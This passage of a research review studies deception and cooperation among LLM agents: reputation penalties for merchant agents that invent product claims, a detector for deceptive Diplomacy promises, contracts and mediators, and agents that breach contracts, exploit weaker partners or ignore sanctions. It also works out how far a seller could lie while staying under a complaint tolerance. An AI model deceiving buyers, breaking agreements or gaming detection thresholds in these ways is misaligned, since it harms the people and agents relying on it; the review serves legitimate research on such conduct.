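The factor 1 + λr increases the penalty per excess complaint for sellers with better reputations, because buyers check a trusted seller's claims less carefully and the same lie therefore leads to fewer complaints. With λ at about 3.6, the penalty is 4.6 times as large for a seller with a perfect reputation as for one with no reputation left. The platform can't measure how much less carefully buyers check, because it doesn't know who was misled, so Yang and colleagues had to assume a value for this.

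They compared CARP with other rules:

| Rule | Sales kept by an honest seller |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 100% |
| Flat penalty, c = 3 | 91% |
| Weighted average that favours recent complaints | 96% |
| Average over the seller's full history | 96% |
| Penalty once excess complaints build up to a threshold | 96% |
| CARP without the tolerance | 89% |
| CARP | 100% |

CARP also had the best overall result for all four models, counting both misled buyers and honest sellers' lost sales. It protects honest sellers partly by design, because the researchers set the tolerance above the rate of mistaken complaints.

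A real platform would have to estimate that rate. Yang and colleagues suggest using the sellers with the fewest complaints, which works if nearly honest sellers are the largest group. But the merchants in their study often invented most of the claims they added. If most sellers did this, the platform could mistake complaints about lies for background noise and set the tolerance too high.

### How much can a careful liar hide?

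A tolerance also leaves room for lies. Suppose a seller invents just enough to keep its complaint rate at τ and never pays a penalty. Let m be the safety margin, so that τ = (1 + m) × p_false. If the seller reaches as many buyers as possible, H equals f, the share of its added claims that are false. Setting D equal to τ, and leaving out random noise, gives

p_det × f + p_false × (1 − f) = (1 + m) × p_false,

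so the most it can hide is

f = m × p_false / (p_det − p_false).

Yang and colleagues report that such a liar would cause harm of 0.023, on a scale from 0 to 1, under their standard settings. The harm rises to 0.088 if p_det falls to 0.3, and to 0.125 if p_false rises from 0.05 to 0.20.

The standard figure looks optimistic. A p_false of 0.05 and a margin of one half match the tolerance of 0.075. With these values, the formula implies that a seller could invent 2.6% of the claims it adds without penalty, even if every misled buyer complains. If only one in ten complained, it could invent half of them. If 7.5% complained, it could invent all of them, because the complaint rate would not exceed the tolerance. Harsher treatment of trusted sellers doesn't help, since a seller within the tolerance isn't penalized, whatever its reputation.

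The tested models made too many false claims to exploit this. When Yang and colleagues told them to stay just below the tolerance, without giving its value, 47% to 77% of the claims the models added were false, and their reputations collapsed. A more capable model might find the tolerance by experimenting.

### Did the merchants learn to be honest?

A penalty can protect buyers without changing a seller's behaviour, because a seller with a bad reputation reaches fewer of them. Yang and colleagues also wanted to know whether the risk of losing sales would make merchants stop lying. They used a method they call SPARC, which adds a short note to a merchant's prompt whenever its reputation falls. Without mentioning honesty, the note said that a recent change to the listing had lowered the merchant's reputation and sales, and told the merchant to reverse it.

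To separate the effects of the penalty and the note, they compared four groups:

| Group | Penalty for complaints | Note in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| A | No | None |
| B | No | General advice to review the listing |
| C | Yes | The same general advice |
| D | Yes | SPARC note |

The general advice was a placebo. It was about as long as the SPARC note and appeared in the same rounds, but contained nothing about reputation or sales.

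Merchants in groups A, B and C invented nearly the same share of their claims, so neither the advice nor the penalty alone made much difference. In group D, when the note stayed in the prompt, the share was 57 and 62 percentage points lower than in group B for the two open models, and 17 and 34 points lower for GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the note appeared only in the round after a merchant's reputation fell, merchants went back to inventing claims once their reputation recovered.

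Yang and colleagues call this self-interested honesty. The label has some support, because the merchants had to work out for themselves which change had hurt them. In 62% to 80% of their explanations, they blamed a claim they had added and decided to remove it. When the prompt instead explained in every round how false claims lead to lost sales, merchants often gave the same kind of explanation, but about half of their added claims were still false, compared with 6% to 31% with SPARC. Sarker and colleagues similarly found that agents knew whom to distrust but didn't act on it.

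But the note also included an order, "Reverse that specific change this round." The version that stayed in the prompt contained an instruction not to reintroduce the change and a warning that doing so would cost merchants sales. No group received this note without a real fall in reputation. Merchants might have obeyed it just as readily without that fall, so the experiment can't show whether they responded to lost sales or obeyed a message about them.

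The result therefore doesn't show that the models learned from an incentive. Their weights never changed, and a merchant that had learned from its losses should have become more honest in group C. Random complaints may make such learning harder. Bereby-Meyer and Roth found that people learned to cooperate much more slowly in a repeated prisoner's dilemma when payoffs were noisy, even though they could see exactly what their partners had done. Better evidence may not be enough to change behaviour either. *Guardrails Between Agents* tested its own record-keeping protocol on Grok agents. Signed records raised the share of proven reports from 42% to 92%, but sanctions didn't change the behaviour of the agents that received them.

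The penalty could still influence whoever runs the merchant. Owners have a reason to add a note like SPARC if they see that false claims reduce sales, but not if they profit from those claims. The platform controls the penalty but usually not the merchant's prompt. A stronger test of learning would be to train merchants on their own sales under CARP and then check whether they stay honest without the note.

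### Detecting deceptive promises in conversation

A listing contains separate claims, but a promise made in conversation has to be interpreted before it can be checked. Duffy and colleagues used a language model to find broken promises after the moves were known. In *Should I Trust You?*, Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to warn Diplomacy players before they acted on a deceptive proposal.

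Their detector, CTRL-D, first translates a message into orders: what the sender promises to do and what it wants the receiver to do. It then uses part of Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy agent, to estimate how well each player would do if either of them acted differently. Suppose Austria promises to help Italy if Italy moves an army, and the estimates are these invented numbers:

| Italy | Austria | Value for Italy | Value for Austria |
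|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps to its own plan | Keeps the promise | 16 | not used |
| Follows the proposal | Keeps the promise | 20 | not used |
| Follows the proposal | Breaks the promise | 9 | 25 |
| Keeps to its own plan | Breaks the promise | not used | 18 |

CTRL-D calculates three differences:

- **Bait** is what Italy gains by following the proposal if Austria is honest: 20 − 16 = 4.
- **Switch** is what Italy loses if it follows the proposal and Austria betrays it: 20 − 9 = 11.
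- **Edge** is what Austria gains if Italy follows the proposal and Austria betrays it: 25 − 18 = 7.

A small neural network uses these numbers and the message's wording to classify the proposal as deceptive or not. Wongkamjan and colleagues trained and tested it on games from *It Takes Two to Lie* (Peskov et al., 2020), in which human players had marked their own messages as true or false.

The test set had 1,000 messages, 80 of them lies. CTRL-D flagged 20 messages, and 19 were lies, a precision of 95%, but it found only 24% of all the lies. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, found 55% of them but also wrongly flagged 412 true messages. Newer models might do better.

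Most of the lies that CTRL-D missed contained no proposal it could translate into orders. When the researchers corrected its translations by hand, it found 30% of the lies. Its one false positive was Germany's player, who could have gained from betraying Russia but kept the promise.

CTRL-D may be better than people at detecting lies, but the evidence is indirect. Peskov and colleagues reported that their own detector predicted lies nearly as well as human players. CTRL-D scored 0.38 and the older detector 0.21 on a measure that combines precision with the share of lies found. The receivers in those games also marked whether they believed each message, but Wongkamjan and colleagues don't report a human score for the 1,000 test messages.

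Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran CTRL-D on a larger collection of games between people and Cicero. Reviewers compared the flagged promises with the senders' final orders and confirmed 73% of the flags. This figure may be a better guide to CTRL-D's precision than the 95%, which is based on only 20 flags. But a confirmed flag doesn't prove a lie, since the sender may have changed its plans.

We can put the results from the first test into the alarm model above, assuming each round contains one such message and an alarm leads to permanent punishment. With CTRL-D, the expected loss from a deviation would be 0.94 points, slightly less than the 1 point it gains. With the corrected translations, the loss would be 1.19 points, enough to deter deviation. With Llama, it would be only 0.15 points, because so many alarms would be false.

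In Diplomacy, players soon see each other's orders, so an early warning is more useful for avoiding a betrayal than for punishing one. A detector like CTRL-D would be more useful for enforcement where actions stay hidden. But CTRL-D depends on Cicero's estimates of what each player stands to gain, and most negotiations have no comparable agent to supply them.

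## Do contracts and mediators work better than punishment?

The punishments described so far require someone to notice a deviation and respond to it. Agents can instead change the game before they play it. They can sign a contract that automatically penalizes anyone who deviates, or let a mediator choose their moves by a rule they know in advance.

### How an automatic payment changes the game

In the prisoner's dilemma used so far, mutual cooperation earns each agent 2 points and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector earns 3 and its victim 0. Suppose both agents sign a contract under which a lone defector pays its victim 2 points. The contract is binding because the payment is automatic, but either agent can still choose to defect. The payoffs become:

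| | Second agent cooperates | Second agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| First agent cooperates | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| First agent defects | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

An agent now earns 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever its partner does, so cooperation is the dominant strategy. The agent has reason to cooperate even if it doesn't trust its partner, punish anyone or expect another round.

Defecting always gains 1 point in the original game, so any payment above 1 is enough to deter it if the enforcer sees every deviation. Like a fine, the payment must be larger if some deviations go undetected.

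Payments can also handle false alarms better than retaliation does. Suppose each agent has its own alarm, which goes off with probability 0.9 if the agent deviates and 0.1 if it doesn't, and an agent whose alarm goes off pays the other. Deviating raises the chance of paying by 0.8, so a payment above 1.25 deters it. Honest agents sometimes pay because of false alarms, but they receive such payments just as often, so they lose nothing on average. In the earlier example with a shared alarm, two-round punishments cut honest agents' expected total from 10 points to 9.37.

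But the alarm must show who deviated. If it shows only that somebody did, one agent has to pay the other, and the agent that receives the money has no reason to avoid setting off the alarm.

Both agents have a reason to sign the contract, since each earns 2 with it and 1 without it. But if one refuses, the other gains nothing by signing, so mutual refusal followed by mutual defection is still an equilibrium, as Tewolde and colleagues note.

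### Who gets the gains from a contract?

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, prove that a different procedure rules out such bad equilibria. One agent proposes a contract and any other agent can veto it. If everyone can observe the whole game and a contract can attach a payment to any action, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the agents the highest possible combined reward. The argument has three steps:

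1. An agent vetoes any contract that leaves it worse off than no contract. The proposer can therefore get at most the highest combined reward minus what the others would earn without a contract.
2. The proposer can reach this limit with a contract that fines any departure from the best joint plan and charges the others a signing fee equal to everything they gain.
3. No other proposal earns the proposer more, so it makes this one and the others accept.

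In the prisoner's dilemma, the highest combined reward is 4 and the partner would earn 1 without a contract. The proposer therefore charges a fee of 1 and ends up with 3 points, leaving its partner with 1. Both agents cooperate fully, but the proposer takes the whole gain. This result no longer holds if several agents can make proposals, because an agent may use its own contract to strengthen its position when another agent proposes one.

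Christoffersen and colleagues also trained small neural networks to propose and accept contracts. In one game, agents eat apples that grow only if somebody cleans a river, and cleaning earns nothing. DeepMind's Diplomacy contracts, which only restrict moves, would not help here, because no selfish agent would agree to clean for free. A contract that pays for each piece of waste removed gives agents a reason to clean. Because a promise alone earns nothing, the contract also leaves little room for the deception that Tirapongprasert and colleagues observed in their apple harvest, where an agent promised to clean and then picked apples.

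Agents that could only give each other voluntary gifts still got the poor results of selfish play. Ordinary training with contracts worked in the prisoner's dilemma but much less well in the river game with four or eight agents, probably because agents began choosing contracts before they had learned how to act under them. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore first trained the agents under random contracts, then let them choose contracts. In nearly all of the more complex games, these agents did at least as well as agents trained by a single controller to maximise the group's reward.

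### How a mediator prevents deviation

A mediator makes the move itself, so an agent that delegates can't deviate. Under the rule described earlier, it cooperates only if both agents delegate and otherwise defects. The first agent's payoffs are then:

| | Second agent delegates | Second agent cooperates | Second agent defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent delegates | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| First agent cooperates | 0 | 2 | 0 |
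| First agent defects | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating is never worse than defecting, and it is better when the partner delegates too. This depends on the mediator's rule. If the mediator cooperated even when only one agent delegated, that agent would get 0 points against a defector.

### Four dilemmas and six models

Tewolde and colleagues compared contracts and mediators with repetition and reputation in CoopEval. They used six versions of models from 2024 and 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. The prompts told every model to maximise its own points in four games:

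- **Prisoner's dilemma:** the game above.
- **Public goods:** three players decide whether to put a token into a fund that multiplies it by 1.5 and splits the result equally.
- **Traveler's dilemma:** two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller earns that amount. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. Both could earn 5, but undercutting to 4 earns 6, and the same temptation recurs all the way down to 2.
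- **Trust game:** an investor decides whether to put another $4 into a business that quadruples the money, while the owner decides whether to share the returns. They earn 10 each if both cooperate and 4 each if neither does.

For mediation and contracts, each agent proposed a design, the agents voted, and the winning design applied to a single round. A contract took effect only if every agent signed it. For repetition and reputation, δ was 0.8 and agents could see the last three rounds. One form of reputation showed the partner's own recent games, and the other also showed the histories of the agents the partner had faced.

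The table gives average welfare on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. The figures for individual games are the average scores that Tewolde and colleagues report, converted to the same scale.

| What agents had | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
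| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's games only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | not tested |
| Reputation, with wider histories | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | not tested |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts and mediation sustained far more cooperation than reputation, as *Guardrails Between Agents* reports. The paper makes the same claim about repetition, but repetition came first in the trust game and close behind in the prisoner's dilemma. Contracts averaged higher than mediation mostly because of the public goods game, and the two averages are too close to rank with confidence.

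The last column shows a simulation of selection. Tewolde and colleagues began with equal shares of each model and, over 1,000 steps, increased the shares of those that scored best against the current population. With no mechanism, less cooperative models displaced the more cooperative ones. With repetition, mediation or contracts, cooperation became almost complete.

In this simulation, the weaker models became rarer, but no model learned. GPT-4o averaged only 0.24 with a mediator, because it sometimes identified delegating as the best choice but randomised anyway to "stay unpredictable". Once such models had mostly disappeared, the threat of retaliation worked about as well as a contract. This suggests that contracts and mediators are most useful when agents face erratic partners, or partners they won't meet again.

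Contracts can also move points from one agent to another. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14 with contracts, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues say Claude was sometimes "overly nice" to partners that occasionally defected.

### Why a good record earned so little

In the reputation games, models defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round. But they cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one with no record. If agents generally behave this way, an agent would get more cooperation by taking a new name than by building a good reputation.

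Partners without a record appeared in the first round, so a simpler explanation may be that cooperation declined over time. Such a decline could also explain why average scores in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 1.54 points at δ = 0.7 to 1.32 at δ = 0.9 when agents could see only their partner's games. A longer future should encourage cooperation, but the scoring gives later rounds more weight when δ is higher, so a decline over time would lower the average.

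### A market where contracts disappointed

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) tested similar arrangements in a market with 18 copies of DeepSeek-V3, a 2024 model. Each agent made one of three goods, losing 1 point for each unit it made and gaining 3 points for each unit it consumed of the other two, so it had to barter. An agent that received an offer could accept it, reject it, or take the goods and give nothing back. Agents could always send messages and remember how their partners had behaved.

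The market ran for 200 rounds. In round 51, the researchers added four programs that always cheated, followed by four more in round 101 and eight in round 151. The scores below are the honest agents' average points, summed over the rounds.

| What agents had besides messages | Rule | Rounds 1–50 | Rounds 151–200 | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | The mediator completes a trade if both sides delegate | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
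| Choice of partners | Agents can drop partners and request new ones | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Regulator | Automatic warnings, fines and suspensions | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Nothing | | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | A breach costs 6 points, which go to the victim | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Reputation | Everyone sees each agent's score | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Court | Filing costs 1; the offender pays 5 and the victim receives 3 | 206 | 189 | 852 |
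| Costly sanctions | An agent pays 1 to take 3 from another | 189 | 160 | 685 |

Mediation did best and was the only arrangement under which scores rose each time more cheats joined. Agents used the mediator for 58% of trades, and nobody cheated in the rest. The mediator was free, so agents who used it gave up only the chance to cheat. Ng and Shen then told language-model agents to sabotage this market, and the most effective attack lowered honest agents' scores by 13%.

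They attribute the poor result of costly sanctions to second-order free-riding. That can't be the whole explanation, because agents that never punished anyone would have traded as they did with messages alone. In the first 50 rounds, before any of the planted cheats had arrived, agents scored 189 with sanctions and 318 with messages alone. Honest agents may have wasted points punishing each other, or the threat of sanctions may have discouraged trade.

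Contracts didn't stop agents from breaking their word. Agents breached 708 of the 3,330 contracts that came due, or 21%. According to Ng and Shen, agents that had paid a penalty became less willing to sign another contract. Agents also rejected 723 contracts and let 725 expire. They completed 2,717 trades when they had contracts, compared with 12,563 when they had only messages.

### Why the two studies disagree on contracts

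Contracts took more work to use in the market than in CoopEval. In CoopEval, agents voted once and signed once to settle the payments for a whole game. In the market, two agents had to propose, review and sign a separate contract for each deal, but they could also trade directly without one.

CoopEval also compared contracts with a baseline that had much less cooperation than the market. Its agents could not exchange messages and played only one round unless a mechanism added more, and nearly all of them defected. In the market, agents could warn each other and avoid partners that had cheated them even without contracts. Honest agents that trusted each other had little to gain from a contract.

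The market's penalty did not depend on the size of the deal. An agent that owed seven units to a partner who had already delivered could save 7 points by not producing them and lose only 6. In CoopEval, agents could set the payment for each action themselves, and 94% of their proposals for the public goods game made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the others did.

The ranking also makes the market result look more negative than it is. Contracts lowered honest agents' scores by 47 points in the first 50 rounds, but in the last 50, with 16 cheats present, agents with contracts scored slightly higher than those with messages alone. Contracts may have given some protection against cheats, but with a large loss of points when there were few of them. Ng and Shen ran each condition only once, so small differences could be due to chance.

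They conclude that preventing deviation works better than punishing it. CoopEval doesn't support this as a general rule, because its contracts let agents defect and then made them pay, and these contracts worked at least as well as mediators. Whether agents have to do the enforcing themselves may matter more. The market's automatic regulator did better than messages alone, while the two arrangements that charged agents for punishing or complaining came last.

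### Contracts that agents write themselves

A contract for a matrix game needs only a number for each action. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents negotiate contract terms for a longer task, CT-Bench. Two players cross a board of coloured squares and give up a chip of the matching colour for each move. One starts with red chips and the other with blue, so they often need each other's help to reach the goal. They can promise to supply chips for each other's later moves, but nothing enforces these promises.

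The researchers tested six models from 2025: GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-30B. Each played against a copy of itself. On average, agents failed to make 32% of the promised payments when they came due, ranging from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen3-30B. Some of these failures came from agents that had run out of chips. In Shi and colleagues' one-round games, Qwen3-30B had kept more promises than any other model, so how often a model keeps its word may depend heavily on the task.

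In one version, the players negotiated which squares they would pay for, and a judge model, Qwen3-235B, turned their agreement into code. After both players approved the code, the software transferred the chips automatically. Average combined reward rose from 0.77 to 0.89 of the maximum.

In another version, the agreement stayed in ordinary language. On every turn, the judge reread the negotiation and decided whether the agreement covered the move, and the software then enforced its decision. On boards where each player needed the other, the results were worse than with no contract at all:

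| Type of contract | Games in which both players reached the goal |
|---|---|
| None | 61% |
| Ordinary language | 46% |
| Code | 79% |

Both kinds of contract covered about 1.3 squares per player, but each player needed help with two, so the players had to make further deals during the game. They made only half as many of these deals with contracts in ordinary language as with contracts in code, often because they thought the contract already covered what they needed. A binding contract can therefore do harm if agents think it covers more than it does.

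When only one player needed help, the code contract raised that player's average reward by 68% and did not significantly change the other player's. In Christoffersen and colleagues' theory, an agent that can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer keeps the whole gain. These models often agreed to equal terms instead, so the stronger player helped without getting much in return.

### What if nobody enforces the document?

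Writing terms down doesn't make an agent follow them. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tested three 2026 models, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6-Sol, as the customer or supplier under a written contract. Over eleven weeks, the customer made payments and the supplier delivered meals. No court or software enforced the terms, and the models were prompted to maximise their own payoff. The other party was a program that kept the contract until the model broke it, then stopped dealing.

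Models broke the contract in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6-Sol did so most often as the customer, typically by withholding the final payment after all the meals had arrived. The program could no longer retaliate at that point, which is the last-round problem that game theory predicts. Claude Opus 5 broke its contract as supplier in 42% of games. In one of them, it stopped delivering once the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of its ingredients.

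Bad luck with prices and deliveries explains little of this. A supplier program that always tried to comply failed in only 2.8% of games, and the models broke contracts about as often when the terms were easy to meet. When the prompt forbade them to break the contract first, or told them that they would deal with the other side again, breach rates fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%. The models also earned less, because much of their advantage had come from cheating.

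Some models seem to prefer enforceable terms when they can choose. *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?* (2026) cites an experiment by Kirshner and colleagues in which models that had to motivate a worker mostly chose enforceable incentive contracts. People in the same role often chose bonuses that relied on trust.

### Commitments without payments

When agents want to cooperate as long as enough others do, a binding commitment may work without payment. Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, simulated a bank with 15 depositors, who would all do well if they stayed but had reason to withdraw if they expected others to. They tested seven models from the GPT, Claude, DeepSeek, GLM, Qwen and MiniMax families. The bank failed in 77% of runs without commitments, and in 26% when depositors could form a coalition whose members had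 to keep their money in and give notice before leaving.

The researchers also let the bank pay depositors to commit. In this and two other financial settings, paid commitments helped the participants who received the money but left the bank, borrower or founder that paid them no better off. Unpaid commitments benefited both sides and attracted more participants early on. Coalition members could also see how many others had joined, so payment wasn't the only difference. No arrangement did best in every setting. When a company's lenders were deciding whether to renew their loans, agreements organised by the borrower worked better than coalitions of lenders.

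### What an enforcer has to provide

Contracts and mediators shift enforcement from the agents to a third party. To enforce an agreement, the third party must see what happened and who did it, which is often hard outside a matrix game. A mediator avoids some of this difficulty by acting for the agents, but only where they can hand over their actions. For example, the mediator in Ng and Shen's market could exchange goods, but it couldn't have repaired a roof or kept a secret on the agents' behalf.

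The enforcer must also be able to collect the payments. In Christoffersen and colleagues' theorem, these can be as large as everything an agent could ever earn in the game, which is 15 points in the prisoner's dilemma at δ = 0.8. An agent without that much money has little to lose, so the enforcer may need a deposit. In Sajja and colleagues' games, the customer would not have been tempted to withhold the final payment if the enforcer had held it from the start.

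Agents also have to trust the enforcer. In CoopEval, the experiment's software carried out every payment and delegated move, so there was no risk of bribery or a misread contract. A language model that interprets agreements can make mistakes, and agents may try to manipulate it. Wyse and colleagues report that their judge was highly accurate, but they did not instruct the players to deceive it.

Even under perfect enforcement, an agent's cooperation doesn't show whether it is honest. In CoopEval, all the models except GPT-4o defected nearly every time when there was no mechanism. They often cooperated under contracts, but most of their explanations still referred to their own payoff. An agent can therefore build a spotless record under automatic payments only because it never had a profitable chance to cheat.

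## Does honesty last when the threat of punishment weakens?

An agent with a clean record may be honest by disposition, or it may be waiting for a profitable chance to cheat. Its partners can't tell which, because both kinds of agent behave alike until that chance comes. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modelled this problem as one agent deciding whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain. The other agent can show that it is reliable only through its actions, so even an untrustworthy agent has a reason to behave well for a while and then exploit the trust it has earned. According to Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), models of this kind typically predict early trust-building and then exploitation, which destroys the trust.

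### When a selfish agent cashes in

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, worked out the timing for an established firm that wants to scare off new rivals. Similar mathematics applies to a seller that wants buyers to trust it. Suppose a seller deals with twenty buyers in turn, and each decides whether to pay in advance:

| | Buyer's points | Seller's points |
|---|---|---|
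| Buyer doesn't pay | 0 | 0 |
| Buyer pays, seller delivers | 1 | 1 |
| Buyer pays, seller keeps the money | −1 | 2 |

Every buyer sees how the seller treated earlier buyers. If buyers knew the seller was selfish, none would pay, because backward induction from a known last round applies here too.

Now suppose that buyers see a 10% chance that the seller is honest by disposition and always delivers. In equilibrium, a selfish seller then behaves as follows, provided it hasn't yet cheated and every earlier buyer has paid:

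| Deal | Buyers' belief that the seller is honest | Chance that the buyer pays | Chance that a selfish seller cheats, if paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 10% | 100% | 0% |
| 17 | 10% | 100% | 22% |
| 18 | 12.5% | 50% | 57% |
| 19 | 25% | 50% | 67% |
| 20 | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The selfish seller delivers in the first sixteen deals because cheating would earn it 2 points once and end its later sales. From the seventeenth deal on, it cheats at random, so each delivery is stronger evidence that the seller is honest. Buyers therefore trust the seller most just before the deal in which a selfish seller is certain to cheat.

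A longer series of deals doesn't lengthen this risky period. With 200 buyers, the selfish seller would deliver to the first 196, leaving only the last four at risk. If it could then return under a new name, it could build trust and cheat again.

High stakes can lead a seller to cheat sooner. Suppose the tenth deal is twelve times the usual size. Cheating earns the seller 24 points. Delivering earns it 12, and the ten remaining deals can add at most 11, for a total of 23, so it cheats. A buyer who foresees this can split the purchase into twelve instalments, so that cheating on any one earns the seller no more than cheating on an ordinary deal.

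The Learned Deviator that Kramár and colleagues built for Diplomacy also cheated late, because it waited until the gain was large and retaliation would be weak. It did not exploit other agents' belief that it was honest.

Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, prove a related result. If a player thinks its partner might always play tit-for-tat, the number of rounds in which anyone defects has a ceiling that doesn't depend on the length of the game. With the payoffs used earlier and a 10% chance of tit-for-tat, the best equilibria have no defection before the last 83 rounds. This bound is loose, so the true figure may be much lower. Cooperation doesn't require either player to be fooled. A player who knows that its partner is selfish may act as if it didn't, as long as the partner isn't sure that it knows, because both gain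 from the pretence. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the theory on people and found that it predicted their behaviour well.

### Partners that can't hit back

An agent has less to fear from a partner that cannot retaliate. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, had four copies of a model share a pool of $120 for up to twelve rounds. Whatever they left in the pool doubled after each round, up to $120, but the pool collapsed if less than $12 remained.

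In the equal version, all four agents chose at the same time and could each take up to $30. In the second, one agent was a "boss" that chose last, after seeing what the others had taken. In the third, this agent was a "king" and could also take everything that was left. In the fourth, the king could tell the others how big the pool was, truthfully or not. The table shows how often the pool lasted all twelve rounds, over five runs with each of six models from 2024 and 2025.

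| Model | Equal agents | Boss | King | King that announces the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Most of the kings that exploited the weaker agents hurt themselves as well. An agent earned 1 point for every $3 it took and a quarter of a point for every dollar left in the pool. If the others had left $90, a king that took it all earned 30 points, while one that took nothing earned 22.5 and had a full pool again in the next round. Taking everything early gained the king 7.5 points but gave up all later rounds. With GPT-4o-mini as king, the four agents together earned an average of 42 points, compared with 1,032 when the agents had equal power.

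A selfish king that calculated correctly would wait until the last round to take a large share. In the surviving runs that Borah shows for GPT-4o and o3, the king did this, taking little in the earlier rounds. The agents had made no promises, but the timing matches the theory of late betrayal.

The evidence on unequal power in negotiation is mixed. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) found that stronger models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose advantage was bargaining skill, took much larger payoffs from weaker ones. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) instead varied the agents' alternatives and time pressure, and found that OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025 mostly ignored their leverage and often conceded more when they were in the stronger position.

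A weak partner can protect itself by asking for a deposit or splitting the deal into instalments. It can also rely on others to punish a partner who cheats, if they will see what happened.

### Agents that don't mind being punished

Deterrence depends on an agent wanting to avoid the sanction. *Guardrails Between Agents* describes a simulated town of ten agents, all copies of a 2026 Grok model, that could punch, intimidate or rob each other and set fire to buildings. Agents could report these crimes, and a proven report brought an automatic sanction. Each agent had a written profile, and Anchor's included an instruction to "manufacture productive conflict".

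In the study that let agents file reports from anywhere, Anchor committed 233 of the 272 crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. In its stated reasoning, Anchor treated a report as more conflict rather than as a penalty.

The sanctions would not have deterred a purely selfish agent either. The paper estimates that an act of intimidation gained an agent 80 points of influence, which raised its pay, and that a proven report lost the offender 210. Agents reported only about a third of crimes, so the expected loss was about 69 points even if every report was proven. They would have had to report at least 38% of crimes to remove the gain. Anchor's persistence alone therefore doesn't show that it was indifferent to punishment. Its stated reasoning is better evidence, and so is an earlier study in which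 crime didn't clearly fall when influence had no effect on pay.

The other nine agents committed 28 crimes when proof depended on witnesses and 11 when a signed record made proof certain. Deterrence may explain the difference, but the prompt in the second condition also included the statement "a reported crime is always proven", which alone could have changed their behaviour.

Yang and colleagues argue more generally that economic theory assumes a seller responds rationally to a known rule, whereas a language model responds to its prompt. A penalty designed to stop a perfectly rational cheat may therefore have no effect on a model whose instructions lead it to act differently.

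One remedy is to block the action. When the town's software blocked all four kinds of crime, none took place, although Anchor kept trying. But software can't detect every misleading message, so it can't block them all. Another remedy is to penalise the owner, who can rewrite the agent's profile.

### Promises too vague to break

Sanctions for broken promises also give agents a reason to promise less. Suppose an agreement is worth 2 points to an agent, but one time in ten something prevents it from delivering. If the penalty for a breach is 25 points, the expected penalty is 2.5, so even an agent that always means to keep its word does better not to sign. In Ng and Shen's market, agents that had been penalized became less willing to sign another contract. A selfish agent can also sound cooperative without committing to anything that others can check.

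Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, compared what agents said with what they did. Groups of five played a common-fund game, and some versions included a manager that could punish and reward. The six models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Grok 3 and Qwen Plus. Software compared each stated contribution with the real one and used GPT-4o-mini to interpret vague statements. A message that stated no intention could not count as a lie.

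When Grok's groups could exchange messages, they contributed in about 95% of rounds, even without a manager. Seyedin and colleagues say that Grok "defects honestly", because it contributed in only 16% of rounds on its own and they flagged just 0.9% of its promises as deceptive. But the 16% comes from games without messages, in which Grok had no promises to break. The low rate of broken promises is therefore not evidence that Grok avoided commitment in order to free-ride.

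It is still unclear whether sanctions make language models' promises vaguer. A partner can protect itself by relying only on promises that state what the agent will do and by when. It can also treat a refusal to sign as a warning, although an honest agent may refuse too, as in the example above. Smaller penalties, or exceptions for events outside the agent's control, would make honest agents more willing to sign.

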